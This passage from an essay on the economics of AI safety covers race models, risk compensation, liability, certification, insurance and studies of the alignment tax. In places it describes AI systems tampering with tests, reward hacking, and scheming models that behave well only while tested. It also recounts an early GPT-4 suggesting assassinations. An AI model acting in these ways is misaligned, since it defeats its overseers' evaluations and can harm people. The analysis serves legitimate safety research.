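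All these models concern developers in a race, but a company with no rivals may compensate as well. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough for its developer to want to release it but not safe enough for the release to benefit society. As an invented example, suppose a release earns the developer $1 billion if all goes well, while a disaster would cost it $4 billion and everyone else $96 billion. The developer will release the system if the probability of disaster is below 20 percent, but when everyone's losses are counted, the release is worthwhile only below about 1 percent. Alignment work that lowers the probability from 25 to 15 percent therefore leads the developer to release a system it would otherwise have withheld, even though the risk to the public is still too high. Teams in the 2013 model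 always build their systems, so the numbers in the table don't include this danger.

Guest and colleagues also warn of a false sense of security, in which alignment work makes people think a system is safer than it is. Rewarded alignment seems especially likely to do this, since it aims to make a system behave well where customers can see it. A developer that takes good behaviour as evidence about hidden goals will compensate for safety it never gained. In the formula, it would choose h as if the free share were 0.2 when it was actually 0.

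Part of a safety gain can also disappear without anybody deciding to take more risk. In Pinter's model of AI agents that divert computing power from their owners' work, firms can pay for checks that make diversion less attractive. When all firms check more, the agents do more useful work, so firms want more human workers and wages rise. Higher wages make the agents' useful work less profitable, which partly restores their incentive to divert. Spending more on checks therefore doesn't always leave people better off, but Pinter finds that a small coordinated shift of money from AI capacity to checking can, because it reduces diversion without reducing useful production.

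### Two links in a chain

The layers may be the wrong picture. An AI agent that runs a company's computer systems has to understand what its users want, and it also has to be free of hidden goals. If either fails, the result could be a disaster, and success at one does not make up for failure at the other. Rewarded and unrewarded alignment are then links in a chain, and

P(safe) = a × h,

where a is the probability that the rewarded link holds.

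A team that lowers h by ε now gains τεe × ah/μ and loses aε/n. Setting these equal cancels a, so h = μ/(τen) however good the rewarded work is, and there is no risk compensation. A more reliable product raises the value of the unrewarded work by making a safe victory more likely, but it also makes winning more attractive, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly.

The probability of a safe outcome then rises in proportion to a. With the numbers used above, h is 25 percent, so raising a from 0.6 to 0.9 raises the probability from 15 to 22.5 percent. Even if rewarded alignment were perfect, the probability could not exceed 25 percent, because customers' money does not raise h.

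A better product need not have a higher a, either. Guest and colleagues give the example of an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained to be as helpful as possible but had not yet trained to be harmless. When a tester posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI progress, it suggested assassinating leaders of the field and named them. Nobody has suggested that OpenAI intended to release this version. But it followed its users' wishes more closely than the finished product did, which made it easier to misuse. Whether such work counts as alignment depends on whether the user's or the developer's intentions matter. Either way, giving some customers more of what they would have liked made the model less safe.

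### When rewarded work makes the rest cheaper

Rewarded work may also make unrewarded work easier. Methods for finding out why a product misbehaves might help engineers look for hidden goals, and a model that follows instructions reliably might be a better assistant for safety research. In that case the tax τ falls, so teams supply more safety. If τ falls from 1 to 0.8 in the example, and rewarded work has no other effect, the probability of a safe outcome rises from 25 to 31 percent.

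Free safety progress also favours caution in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because a careful firm has to give up less speed. In the two-layer model, it makes caution less beneficial without changing how much a careful firm has to give up.

A real technique could do both. Suppose that rewarded work supplies a free layer of protection, a, and also lowers τ. The condition for equilibrium is still

P(safe) = μ(1 − a)/(τen),

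as long as the result lies between a and 1. If a is 0.2 and τ falls by 20 percent, from 1 to 0.8, the two changes cancel and the probability of a safe outcome stays at 25 percent. Competition has then used up the breakthrough exactly, as in GovAI's puzzle. If τ falls by half, the probability rises to 40 percent. Under no information, then, a modest free share helps only if the same work cuts the cost of what remains by a larger proportion.

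This affects how governments and charities should spend money on alignment. Guest and colleagues recommend that they favour work that reduces risk the most relative to the usefulness it adds, because developers already have strong reasons to make their systems useful and grants for that might only replace the developers' own spending. This advice favours alignment work that customers don't reward. But if an outside body gives every team a finished safeguard, teams can respond by doing less safety work themselves, just as they can when product work makes their systems safer. A grant that makes the remaining safety work faster or cheaper gives them a reason to do more of it.

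### Why effort moves to what customers can see

So far, each team has chosen h by weighing the race against the danger. A company also has a limited number of skilled people, so working on one problem leaves them less time for others. Economists have a standard model of this tradeoff. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) analyze how an employer should pay someone whose job has several parts when the employer can measure only some of them.

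Their leading example is the debate over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favor of the narrow skills on the test. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina went further and gave students the answers, to improve her performance rating.

Suppose the employer can measure task 1 exactly but cannot measure task 2 at all, and the employee will do some of task 2 without extra pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward per unit of task 1 then reduces to

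α = B₁ − B₂d.

B₁ and B₂ are what one more unit of task 1 and of task 2 is worth to the employer, and d is the amount of task 2 the employee gives up for each extra unit of task 1. Suppose B₁ = 1, B₂ = 3 and d = 0.5. The best reward for task 1, the measured task, is then −0.5, so the employer should discourage that task even though it is valuable. If each extra unit of task 1 instead adds half a unit of task 2, d is −0.5 and the best reward is 2.5.

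An AI company is like the employee, and its customers pay for task 1, the alignment work whose results they can see. Customers have little reason to subtract B₂d, because the harm from neglected work on hidden goals would fall mostly on other people. They will pay about 1 for each unit whether the ideal reward is −0.5 or 2.5. So customers can reward visible alignment work too much or too little, depending on the sign of d.

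Holmstrom and Milgrom's result for a building contractor resembles the chain. The homeowner can check whether the work finishes on time but cannot measure the contractor's attention to detail, and the job is worthless without any. The best contract is then a flat fee with no bonus for punctuality, even if the contractor does not mind financial risk, because a bonus would lead the contractor to put all their effort into finishing on time. The result assumes that people do some work willingly without a bonus, which is plausible for many safety researchers. But customers cannot pay an AI company a flat fee in this way, because its income depends on sales.

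Managers have more choice inside the company. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should put easy-to-measure tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, with stronger incentives for the first. This supports having a separate team that works on unrewarded alignment and whose pay does not depend on the product. The company must still decide, in the middle of a race, how large the team should be and whether it can delay a release.

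The same problem can arise between a company and its own AI system. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, treat the developer as the employer and the AI as the employee. The developer's evaluations cover only some aspects of the quality of the AI's work. Wang and Huang prove that a system whose behaviour responds to those evaluations will put no more effort into the other aspects than the developer would want, and usually less. For example, suppose two aspects are equally important but only one is evaluated, quality grows with the square root of effort, and the evaluations drive half of the system's behaviour. The system then puts 20 percent of its effort into the unevaluated aspect, when the developer would have wanted 50 percent.

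Wang and Huang expect the gap to widen as AI agents use more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give at least 55 aspects of quality and 20 tools give at least 210. A developer that can check five aspects per tool would cover about nine tenths of the 55 but less than half of the 210.

However, the theorem concerns how a system divides a fixed amount of effort. If better training also increases the system's total effort, or makes it give more weight to the developer's actual goals, the neglected aspects can improve even if their share of effort remains too small. Holmstrom and Milgrom's d could also be positive for one technique and negative for another.

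Rewarded alignment could act as a separate layer, as a link in a chain, or as a way to make the remaining work easier. Which of these it does is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between alignment methods.

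## When does a market pay for AI safety?

The models so far assume that customers pay for some alignment work and not for the rest. Economists have long studied when customers pay for safety in cars, medicines and household goods, and Askell and colleagues apply their answers to AI. A company in any industry has three ordinary reasons to make its products safe. Customers may pay more for a safer product or refuse to buy a dangerous one, injured people may sue, and regulators may fine the company or stop its sales.

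Companies would spend the right amount on safety if everyone knew how dangerous each product was and its maker paid for all the harm it did. No industry fully meets these conditions, but some come closer than others. Drug companies, like AI companies, gain from being first to market, yet they haven't raced to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, lawsuits and customers' reactions make established industries bear more of the cost of their failures.

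They expect these incentives to be weaker for AI. Customers can't inspect a neural network, just as they can't inspect the software that flies an aircraft. The developer may not understand the system well either, and an overconfident developer will spend too little on safety even when it has strong reasons to care about it. Regulators also have difficulty assessing these systems, and a developer that dislikes one country's rules can often move to another.

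Much of the harm may also fall on people who never bought the product, as when a car with faulty brakes hits a pedestrian. Economists call this a negative externality, and buyers have little reason to pay more to prevent it. Lawsuits can make up for this only up to the amount the company can pay, since a disaster larger than that costs it nothing extra. If a single new system could put its developer years ahead of everyone else, the developer might also gain so much that customers' opinions would hardly matter.

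### What buyers can judge

Economists sort the qualities of a product by when a buyer can judge them. A buyer can check the colour of a coat before paying for it, but has to wear it to learn whether it is warm. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni described a further kind, credence qualities, which a buyer can't judge even after ordinary use. One of their examples was having an appendix removed. The patient feels the same afterwards whether the appendix was diseased or healthy, and so never learns whether the surgeon's advice was good.

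Businesses can easily judge how well a model follows instructions. They can try several models on their own work before choosing one, and within a few weeks of use they will discover most of what they missed in the trial.

Reward hacking is harder to classify because the answer depends on the buyer as well as the fault. If a coding system tampers with its tests, a software company's engineers may find the problem by reading the code, but a restaurant with no programmers may never trace it. The same behaviour can therefore be an ordinary defect for the software company and a credence quality for the restaurant.

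Scheming is the hardest for buyers to judge, because even a year of satisfied use gives them hardly any evidence against it. Askell and colleagues point out that buyers can wait to see which systems fail, but that this is a poor strategy when a failure might be catastrophic or irreversible.

George Akerlof's 1970 paper on the market for "lemons", American slang for bad used cars, explains what happens when buyers can't judge quality. Suppose half the used cars in a town are worth $10,000 to a buyer and half are lemons worth $4,000. Owners of good cars won't accept less than $8,000. Buyers who can't tell the cars apart will offer at most the average value, $7,000, so the owners of good cars don't sell, even though buyers would pay up to $10,000 for a car they knew was good. Buyers then realise that only lemons are left, and the price drops to $4,000.

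Suppose an AI developer can choose how carefully to align its system. With invented numbers, a carefully aligned system is worth $100 to a customer, a carelessly aligned one is worth $40, and the extra care costs the developer $20 per customer. The care adds $60 of value for $20. But if customers can't tell the two systems apart, both sell for the same price, and a developer that skips the care saves $20 per customer. Customers who expect developers to skip it will pay only $40.

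An AI developer may not know whether its own system is scheming to pursue hidden goals, whereas sellers in Akerlof's used-car market know whether their cars are lemons. The owner of a good car can prove its quality by offering a warranty, which would be expensive for anyone selling a lemon. If developers offered warranties against scheming, the most generous ones might come from the most optimistic developers instead of the most careful.

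### Firms that pay for fewer errors

For errors that buyers do notice, the market may work fairly well. In Tsoy's supply-chain model, the provider and the competing firms, such as travel agencies with a booking chatbot, make their decisions in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety data to collect and train on.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over an access fee.
3. Each firm decides how much safety data of its own to add.
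4. The firms decide how much to sell, and prices adjust until customers buy all of it.

A firm's cost per sale is

c = a + b/N^β, where N = k + n^ρ.

N is the amount of useful safety data behind the firm's chatbot, combining the firm's own data, k, with the provider's, n. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data are less relevant to travel bookings than the firm's own. The cost with a perfectly trained model is a. The parameter b measures how expensive errors are for the firm, and β measures how quickly errors become rarer as data accumulate.

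A firm adds data until the next example costs as much as the errors it would prevent. This gives the firm a target for N,

N* = (βAb/λ)^(1/(1+β)),

where λ is the price of an example and A is how sensitive the firm's profit is to its cost per sale. Suppose β is 1 and Ab/λ is 10,000, so that the target is 100. If the provider's data do the work of 36 of the firm's own examples, the firm adds 64. If the provider's contribution rises to 50, the firm cuts its own to 50. The provider's extra work saves the firm money but makes the chatbot no safer until the provider's contribution alone exceeds 100.

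Competition between the firms raises safety investment above the level that would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency whose chatbot makes fewer mistakes has lower costs and can sell more, partly by taking customers from other agencies. Taking those customers benefits the agency but not the industry as a whole. If β is 1 and the firms' products are halfway between unrelated and interchangeable, Tsoy's formulas imply that two firms each aim for 15 percent more safety data than would be best for the industry, and five firms each aim for 53 percent more.

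However, this doesn't mean that more competitors make products safer. Each of the five firms also sells less, so it gains less from a lower cost per sale. In this example, each of the five aims for 17 percent less safety data than each of two firms would, but the industry's best level falls by even more.

In the basic model, the provider pays nothing for errors and gains from preventing them only through higher fees. But the provider pays for its data before the bargaining starts, and the firms keep part of what the data are worth. Suppose fees are flat subscriptions, the provider has half the bargaining power and ρ is 0.5. As long as the firms are adding data too, the provider collects only a quarter as much data as would be best for the industry. The firms would gain by jointly paying for more, but each bargains alone. Fees that rise with use worsen the shortfall because they discourage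 sales and reduce the provider's gain from the same improvement.

A large number of firms can offset this, because the same safety data serves all of them. With enough firms, the provider does so much safety work that the firms stop adding their own.

Tsoy also considers several providers, though less formally. If firms find it costly to switch, competition between providers lowers the fees but leaves safety investment unchanged, because it affects how the gains are shared, not their size. In the 2013 race model, by contrast, an extra team usually makes everyone less careful. The two results are compatible because Tsoy's providers aren't racing. Extra safety data doesn't make the model less useful or delay its release, so a provider doesn't fall behind by being careful.

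The formula for N* also suggests how badly the market might handle the catastrophic risks that Tsoy leaves out. The target depends on b, which includes only the costs that fall on the firm. When β is 1, a firm that pays for 1 percent of the harm from its errors aims for a tenth as much safety data as a firm that pays for all of it. If a hidden goal costs the firm nothing before a disaster, b is zero, so the target is also zero.

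Changing who is legally responsible helps only if it makes somebody pay for harm that nobody paid for before. If a court moves part of the firms' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees to match and safety stays the same. New liability leads to more safety data if more training can prevent most of the errors that the liability covers. Otherwise, the liability mainly shrinks the business, which leaves less reason to invest.

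### The right liability and the wrong rival

Firms in Tsoy's model choose how much safety to buy, but not when to release. Choi and colleagues study the timing of release, starting with a company that has no rivals and owns a technology that may be unsafe. If the technology is safe, the company earns 1 and its customers gain C on top of what they pay. If it is unsafe, it does harm D, and the company has to pay L of that.

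In the simplest case the company must decide now, without testing. It releases the technology if the probability that it is unsafe is below 1/(1 + L). For society as a whole, release is worthwhile below (1 + C)/(1 + C + D). The two limits are the same when

L = D/(1 + C).

Suppose the customers gain as much as the company (C = 1) and the harm would be 100. Society should then accept a risk of up to about 2 percent, and a liability of 50 makes the company accept the same risk. With a liability of 20, the company would accept a risk of almost 5 percent. With a liability of 100, the full harm, it would refuse any risk above 1 percent, because it would pay for all the damage while collecting only half the benefit. The formula for L stays the same if the company can also test the technology before releasing it.

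For a company without rivals, a well-chosen liability rule is enough to align private and social incentives, but a first-mover advantage can make them diverge. Suppose two firms have technologies so similar that both are safe or both are unsafe, with a 10 percent chance of being unsafe. A period of testing would show for certain whether they are safe. Liability is 10, which is the right level if C is 1 and D is 20. Releasing immediately brings an expected loss of 0.1 in the first period, so the two firms would together do best to wait.

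Now suppose the firm that releases first keeps a larger market share afterwards, and the later period counts as much as the first. The outcome depends on the size of that share.

- At 55 percent, being first is worth 0.045, and both firms wait.
- At 70 percent, it is worth 0.18. This is more than the expected loss, so each firm releases at once whatever it expects the other to do.
- At 60 percent, it is worth 0.09. A firm that expects its rival to wait will wait too. But if it expects its rival to release, it will do the same, because the two would share the market and each would bear only half of the expected loss.

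Choi and colleagues attribute the rush in the 60 percent case to the fear of missing out. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, the firms could end up either rushing or waiting, and both prefer the outcome where both wait.

Higher liability could offset the first-mover advantage. In the 70 percent case, raising liability from 10 to just above 12.6 would make each firm wait whatever the other did. But a court would need to know how large the advantage was to set liability at the right level. Choi and colleagues suggest reducing the advantage itself, for instance through public support for open models, and regulating release directly where that isn't possible.

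Competition can also make firms too slow. If testing reveals little and the technologies are alike, each firm may delay release and let its rival find out whether the technology is safe. The model leaves out safety investment, since its firms only choose when to release. In a real race, a company decides how much safety work to do and when to stop, and customers' willingness to pay affects both decisions.

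### Certificates and tests

Customers could pay for qualities they can't see if somebody they trusted could see them. In the earlier example, customers valued a careful system at $60 more than a careless one, and the care cost $20. Suppose an independent laboratory now tests every system. Careful systems always pass, and the test catches a fraction d of the careless ones. Customers pay $100 for a system with a certificate and $40 for one without. A developer then gains from being careful if

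d × $60 > $20.

The test has to catch only a little more than a third of careless systems. So even a certificate based on a mediocre test can support a market for safety if customers value safety enough.

For scheming, both numbers on the left may be close to zero. Customers will pay little extra to prevent harm that falls mostly on others, and a system that recognises a test can behave well until it is over. If scheming systems can get a certificate as easily as aligned ones, the certificate should earn no extra money.

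But d depends on the state of research. If scientists found a reliable way to detect hidden goals from a model's internal workings, buyers could check before purchase for goals they previously could never have discovered. This research might earn its developer nothing at first and still make later alignment work more profitable.

AI companies can already get certified to ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for how an organisation manages AI, including how it assesses risks and who is responsible for them. Auditors check these procedures, and good procedures probably make a bad product less likely. But they are weak evidence about any particular model's goals, because a company could follow all of them and still train a system that schemes.

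### When a minimum standard backfires

A government can spare buyers some of this trouble by banning products that fall below a minimum standard. But *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds that a weak standard can make products less safe.

In one model, a general-purpose developer builds a system, a specialist adapts it for a particular use, and the two share the revenue. In the simplest version, the revenue equals the final level of safety, so the market pays for safety. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If they split the revenue equally and there are no rules, each adds 0.25. The product reaches a safety level of 0.5, and each company makes a profit of 0.1875.

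Suppose the regulator forbids the specialist to sell anything with a safety level below 0.49, which the product already exceeds. The developer can then stop doing safety work, because the specialist must supply the whole 0.49 or leave the market. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, the specialist's falls to about 0.005, and the product becomes slightly less safe. With a floor of 0.38, the developer would do the same, and safety would fall by almost a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that, however the two companies divide the revenue, some weak floor on the specialist alone lowers safety, provided each company gets a share.

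Stronger floors on both companies work much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Both companies would have liked to agree to this without a regulator, but the specialist moves last and would have earned more by breaking its promise once the developer had done its part. Regulation makes the promise binding, which may be one reason some companies ask for it.

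Tsoy finds instead that a minimum standard never lowers safety, whether it applies to the provider or to the firms. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' model, which uses a simpler cost formula and leaves out competition between the firms and the details of bargaining.

The two models also differ in how the downstream company responds when the upstream one does less. Without regulation, Laufer's specialist adds the same 0.25 whatever it receives, so a developer that does less has a less safe product and earns less revenue. A regulatory floor forces the specialist to make up the shortfall, so the developer no longer loses out by doing less. Tsoy's firms make up the shortfall even without a floor, because they add data until they reach their target. A floor below that target therefore has no effect.

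Which model is more realistic probably depends on the fault. A travel agency will keep correcting bad legal advice until it is rare enough, much as Tsoy assumes. But the agency cannot make up for a provider's neglect of hidden goals, so a standard for hidden goals would have to apply to the provider. However, strict standards in Tsoy's model can reduce profits so much that firms stop using AI or the provider leaves the market.

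### Insurance

Insurance could put a price on a risk that buyers don't understand. If insuring a business costs $3 million a year when it uses one model and $1 million when it uses another, its managers don't need to know anything about alignment to prefer the second model, and that model's developer can charge more. Insurers can also monitor the companies they cover, refuse to insure reckless ones, and pay for safety research.

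But insurance also weakens the incentive to be careful, because somebody else pays for the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh this problem. Trout finds little room for improvement with small risks and with accidents that hurt a product's own buyers, since customers and courts already punish careless companies. There is more room with catastrophes that hurt outsiders, where ordinary markets do worst.

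Such insurance is unlikely to appear by itself. Ordinary policies typically exclude catastrophic risks, and a developer that could never pay for a catastrophe has little reason to insure against one. Trout therefore proposes that governments require this insurance, ideally from a specialised insurer that the major developers own together. Developers couldn't meet the requirement by insuring themselves through a subsidiary. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so some caution is warranted, but he also acknowledges cases in other industries where insurers underpriced risks to win business or encouraged box-ticking.

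In 2026 insurers were mostly moving away from covering AI risk. In August, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported that they seemed to be preparing to exclude it. By November, exclusions were spreading through both general liability policies and the policies that cover professional mistakes, and most businesses hadn't checked theirs, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally argues that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. Her company aims to supply insurers with the evidence to price AI risk, so she benefits from concern about it.

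Other policies don't mention AI at all. In *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, Rosanes (2026) describes a market with no clear standard, where this silence could lead to disputes over claims. New exclusions may also cause disputes, as Lyons (2026) expects in *Arising Out of AI?*.

An exclusion doesn't reward a careful developer as a lower premium would, because it applies whichever model the business uses. It may still help indirectly, because a business that has lost its cover has to pay for its chatbot's mistakes itself, and so has more reason to pay for a reliable chatbot. This corresponds to a higher b in Tsoy's model. The effect is limited to losses that would fall on the business, so the reward for work on hidden goals hardly changes.

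Insurers need records of past losses to charge different premiums for different models, and they still have few. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits. Businesses that merely use AI rarely appear in these cases. An insurer can't learn much from such data about which model is less likely to ruin a customer's accounts, and can learn even less about which is more likely to have hidden goals.

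Some startups hope to collect better evidence themselves. According to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading. Harbor just raised $10 million* (2026), the San Francisco company Harbor wants to monitor every AI agent that a client runs, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk. Such an insurer would see which models' agents it blocked most often, and could charge users of those models more. That would give developers a direct financial reason to make agents that behave well under monitoring.

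## Has alignment training made models more useful?

Customers can easily judge whether a model follows instructions, so training models to follow them is the alignment work most likely to pay for itself. The early history of chatbots suggests that it did. RLHF turned awkward language models into products that people liked, and some alignment researchers conclude that the alignment tax can already be negative. Yet several studies since 2025 have found that safety training makes models worse at other tasks. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers started with different models and trained them to do different things.

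### InstructGPT

OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict the next word of internet text, which is not quite the same as doing what a customer asks. In one example, a user asks in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responds with three more story assignments, while its successor InstructGPT writes the story.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how they made InstructGPT from GPT-3. They hired about 40 contractors and took most of their prompts from customers who were trying out earlier versions. The contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The team then applied RLHF, using about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and about 31,000 to train InstructGPT to score well on it.

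Contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to those from the full GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT about 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences. InstructGPT also made up information less often on tasks such as summarising a document, doing so 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

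InstructGPT improved mostly by doing what users wanted, whether or not that was safe. When told to be respectful, it produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction, this advantage disappeared, and when told to be toxic, it was much more toxic than GPT-3.

Alignment training also made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 at first on several public benchmarks, including two reading comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), a test of common sense (HellaSwag) and translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues reduced these losses by mixing some of GPT-3's original next-word training into the last stage of RLHF. This improved scores on every affected benchmark and raised HellaSwag above GPT-3's level, and contractors liked the answers about as much as before. But the model was still worse than GPT-3 at reading comprehension and translation. The researchers also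 tried a stronger penalty for differing from the starting model, but this removed much of the improvement in answers and didn't fully restore the reading scores.

The final training run for the largest model used less than 2 percent of the computing power that went into GPT-3. Leike's higher estimate also counts the cost of people. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones, at least for their customers' tasks. A competitor that had skipped this work to save time would have had a worse product. The project came from OpenAI's alignment team, so it is an example of alignment research making a product more valuable, whatever its effect on the pace of AI.

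### Larger models lost less

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) report similar work at Anthropic. Unlike OpenAI's team, they trained their models to be harmless as well as helpful. Contractors chose the more helpful of two answers in some conversations, and in others they tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful.

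Alignment training lowered the benchmark scores of small models, an effect Bai and colleagues call a severe alignment tax, but it improved the scores of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters on almost every test. It also improved the programming scores of models already trained on code, presumably because it made them better at following instructions.

However, the larger models improved only when the prompt contained no worked examples, and otherwise scored about the same as before. This suggests that the training mostly made existing abilities easier to use rather than making the models more intelligent, since a worked example also shows a model without this training what kind of answer the user wants. That is still valuable to customers, who would rather not write examples.

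These results also do not show how harmlessness training alone affected usefulness. Bai and colleagues compared the fully trained models with raw ones, so a gain from helpfulness training could have hidden a smaller loss from harmlessness training. They did find that the two goals conflict. A reward model trained mainly on one kind of judgement did much worse than chance at predicting the other, though larger reward models handled a mixture of the two better. It was also far easier to get harmful answers from models trained only to be helpful.

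### The tax on reasoning

Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked whether such a model could learn to refuse harmful requests without getting worse at reasoning. They started with s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by training an ordinary 32-billion-parameter chat model to reason. They then trained it on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals, going through the set five times.

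They tried two sets of refusals. In DirectRefusal, each refusal follows a short, fixed piece of reasoning, while in SafeChain the model reasons at length first. The reasoning score below averages two mathematics tests and one graduate-level science test. The last column gives the share of 1,000 harmful questions that received a harmful answer.

| | Reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
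| Original chat model | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After reasoning training and SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After reasoning training and DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

SafeChain halved the harmful answers but lowered the model's reasoning score by 7 points. DirectRefusal almost eliminated them, but the score fell by 31 points, which left the model worse at reasoning than the chat model it came from. A company selling help with mathematics would not accept a loss that large.

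The second row also shows a bad result for developers. Reasoning training, which is capability work, more than tripled the rate of harmful answers and created a safety problem that someone then had to fix.

Huang and colleagues conclude that a trade-off between reasoning and safety seems unavoidable in this kind of training. I think "unavoidable" is too strong, even qualified by "seems". The model's safety training consisted only of refusals, with no ordinary problems mixed in to maintain its other skills, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their process simplifies what companies do. The trade-off also varied widely between models. SafeChain lowered the science test score of another reasoning model, based on DeepSeek's R1, by only 1 point, though it reduced harmful answers by just 9 points. A third model lost 8 points on the science test and gave slightly more harmful answers than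 before.

It is also unclear which form of safety data works best. Data with long reasoning did less damage than data with short reasoning in this experiment, but *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites another study in which shorter reasoning gave the better trade-off.

### Avoiding the damage

If the tax comes from safety training accidentally overwriting other skills, better training methods should reduce it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, propose one. Training changes a model's parameters in many small steps, each in the direction that most improves the current task. A step that improves refusals may also move the model in a direction that harms its ability to follow instructions, for example. Sun and colleagues estimate the directions that matter for general skills from a few hundred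 examples, and remove that part of each safety step:

g′ = g − Σ(g·u)u.

Here g is the original step, g′ is the corrected one, and the u's are perpendicular directions of length 1 that cover the general skills to protect. Suppose a safety step goes 3 units east and 4 north, and movement east or west affects a skill worth keeping. The method cancels the movement east and keeps the 4 units north. This protects the skill only approximately, because the important directions change as training continues and a few hundred examples can't represent everything a model can do.

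The next table compares ordinary safety training with the corrected version for two small models. The scores are percentages, and higher is better.

| | Before safety training | Ordinary training | Corrected training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B: resisting harmful requests | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 |
| Qwen 7B: following precise instructions | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| Qwen 7B: general knowledge | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 |
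| Llama 8B: resisting harmful requests | 56.6 | 99.9 | 94.5 |
| Llama 8B: following precise instructions | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 |
| Llama 8B: general knowledge | 71.1 | 69.0 | 70.0 |

The correction nearly eliminated Qwen's loss in following instructions, probably the loss customers would notice most. But Qwen's general knowledge was slightly worse than under ordinary training, and Llama recovered only part of its lost skill and became somewhat less safe.

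These individual scores are more informative than the headline result, an "average gain" for Qwen of 34 percent after ordinary safety training and 43 percent after the corrected version. That figure averages the percentage changes on ten tests, so a large relative change on one test can dominate it. The average gain after ordinary training was 34 percent even though Qwen's scores fell on all six tests of general ability. Most of the further rise to 43 percent comes from one test of factual questions. Qwen answered 3.3 percent of them correctly before safety training, 0.5 percent after ordinary training and 3.0 percent after the corrected version. Sun and colleagues advise readers to look at the individual tests.

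Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, get better results from a similar idea. Each layer of a model multiplies its input by a table of parameters, W. If K stands for the inputs that the layer receives when the model works on general tasks, its outputs are WK. Niu and colleagues allow only those changes Δ for which ΔK is zero, or very close to it. Then

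(W + Δ)K = WK,

and the layer treats those general tasks as it did before, while its response to harmful requests can change.

Researchers compared safety-trained versions of Llama and Qwen with the originals on seven benchmarks of general ability. In 13 of the 14 comparisons, the safety-trained model scored higher than the original or less than 1 point lower. The exception was a 3-point fall for Llama on a test of instruction following. On one standard set of harmful requests, the share that succeeded fell from 7.5 to 0.2 percent for Llama and from 13.8 to 0.5 percent for Qwen. For this kind of safety, in models of this size, the loss in performance was close to zero.

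Niu and colleagues also ran a comparison that casts doubt on the phrase "safety tax". Safety training with a common method that learns directly from people's preferences cut Llama's score on school mathematics from 75 to 63 percent. Applying the same method to preferences for *helpful* answers cut it to 60 percent. So at least in this case, the loss seems to come from retraining a finished model on a narrow set of examples, not from the safety content of those examples.

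Researchers are still trying to lower the alignment tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, a 2025 review, concluded that earlier remedies still left models slightly less capable. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) proposes avoiding this loss in reasoning models by first teaching them to reason about safety, then selecting moderately difficult examples and rewarding answers that can be checked.

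Tsoy assumes that extra safety data need not make a model less useful, citing Sun and colleagues and Niu and colleagues. Niu and colleagues' results support that assumption fairly well for refusals, and Sun and colleagues' results support it less well. Neither paper tests a model with more than 8 billion parameters. If larger models lose less usefulness, as they did at Anthropic in 2022, these results overstate the loss. But Huang and colleagues found a large loss at 32 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't prevent it.

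### The first month of alignment and the last

The recent papers started with different kinds of models than the 2022 ones. Ouyang and colleagues started with a raw model that barely followed instructions. Sun and colleagues and Niu and colleagues started with chat models that developers had already trained to follow instructions, and Huang and colleagues used reasoning models built on a chat model of this kind. These last three groups all measured how much worse an already usable model became when they added more refusals.

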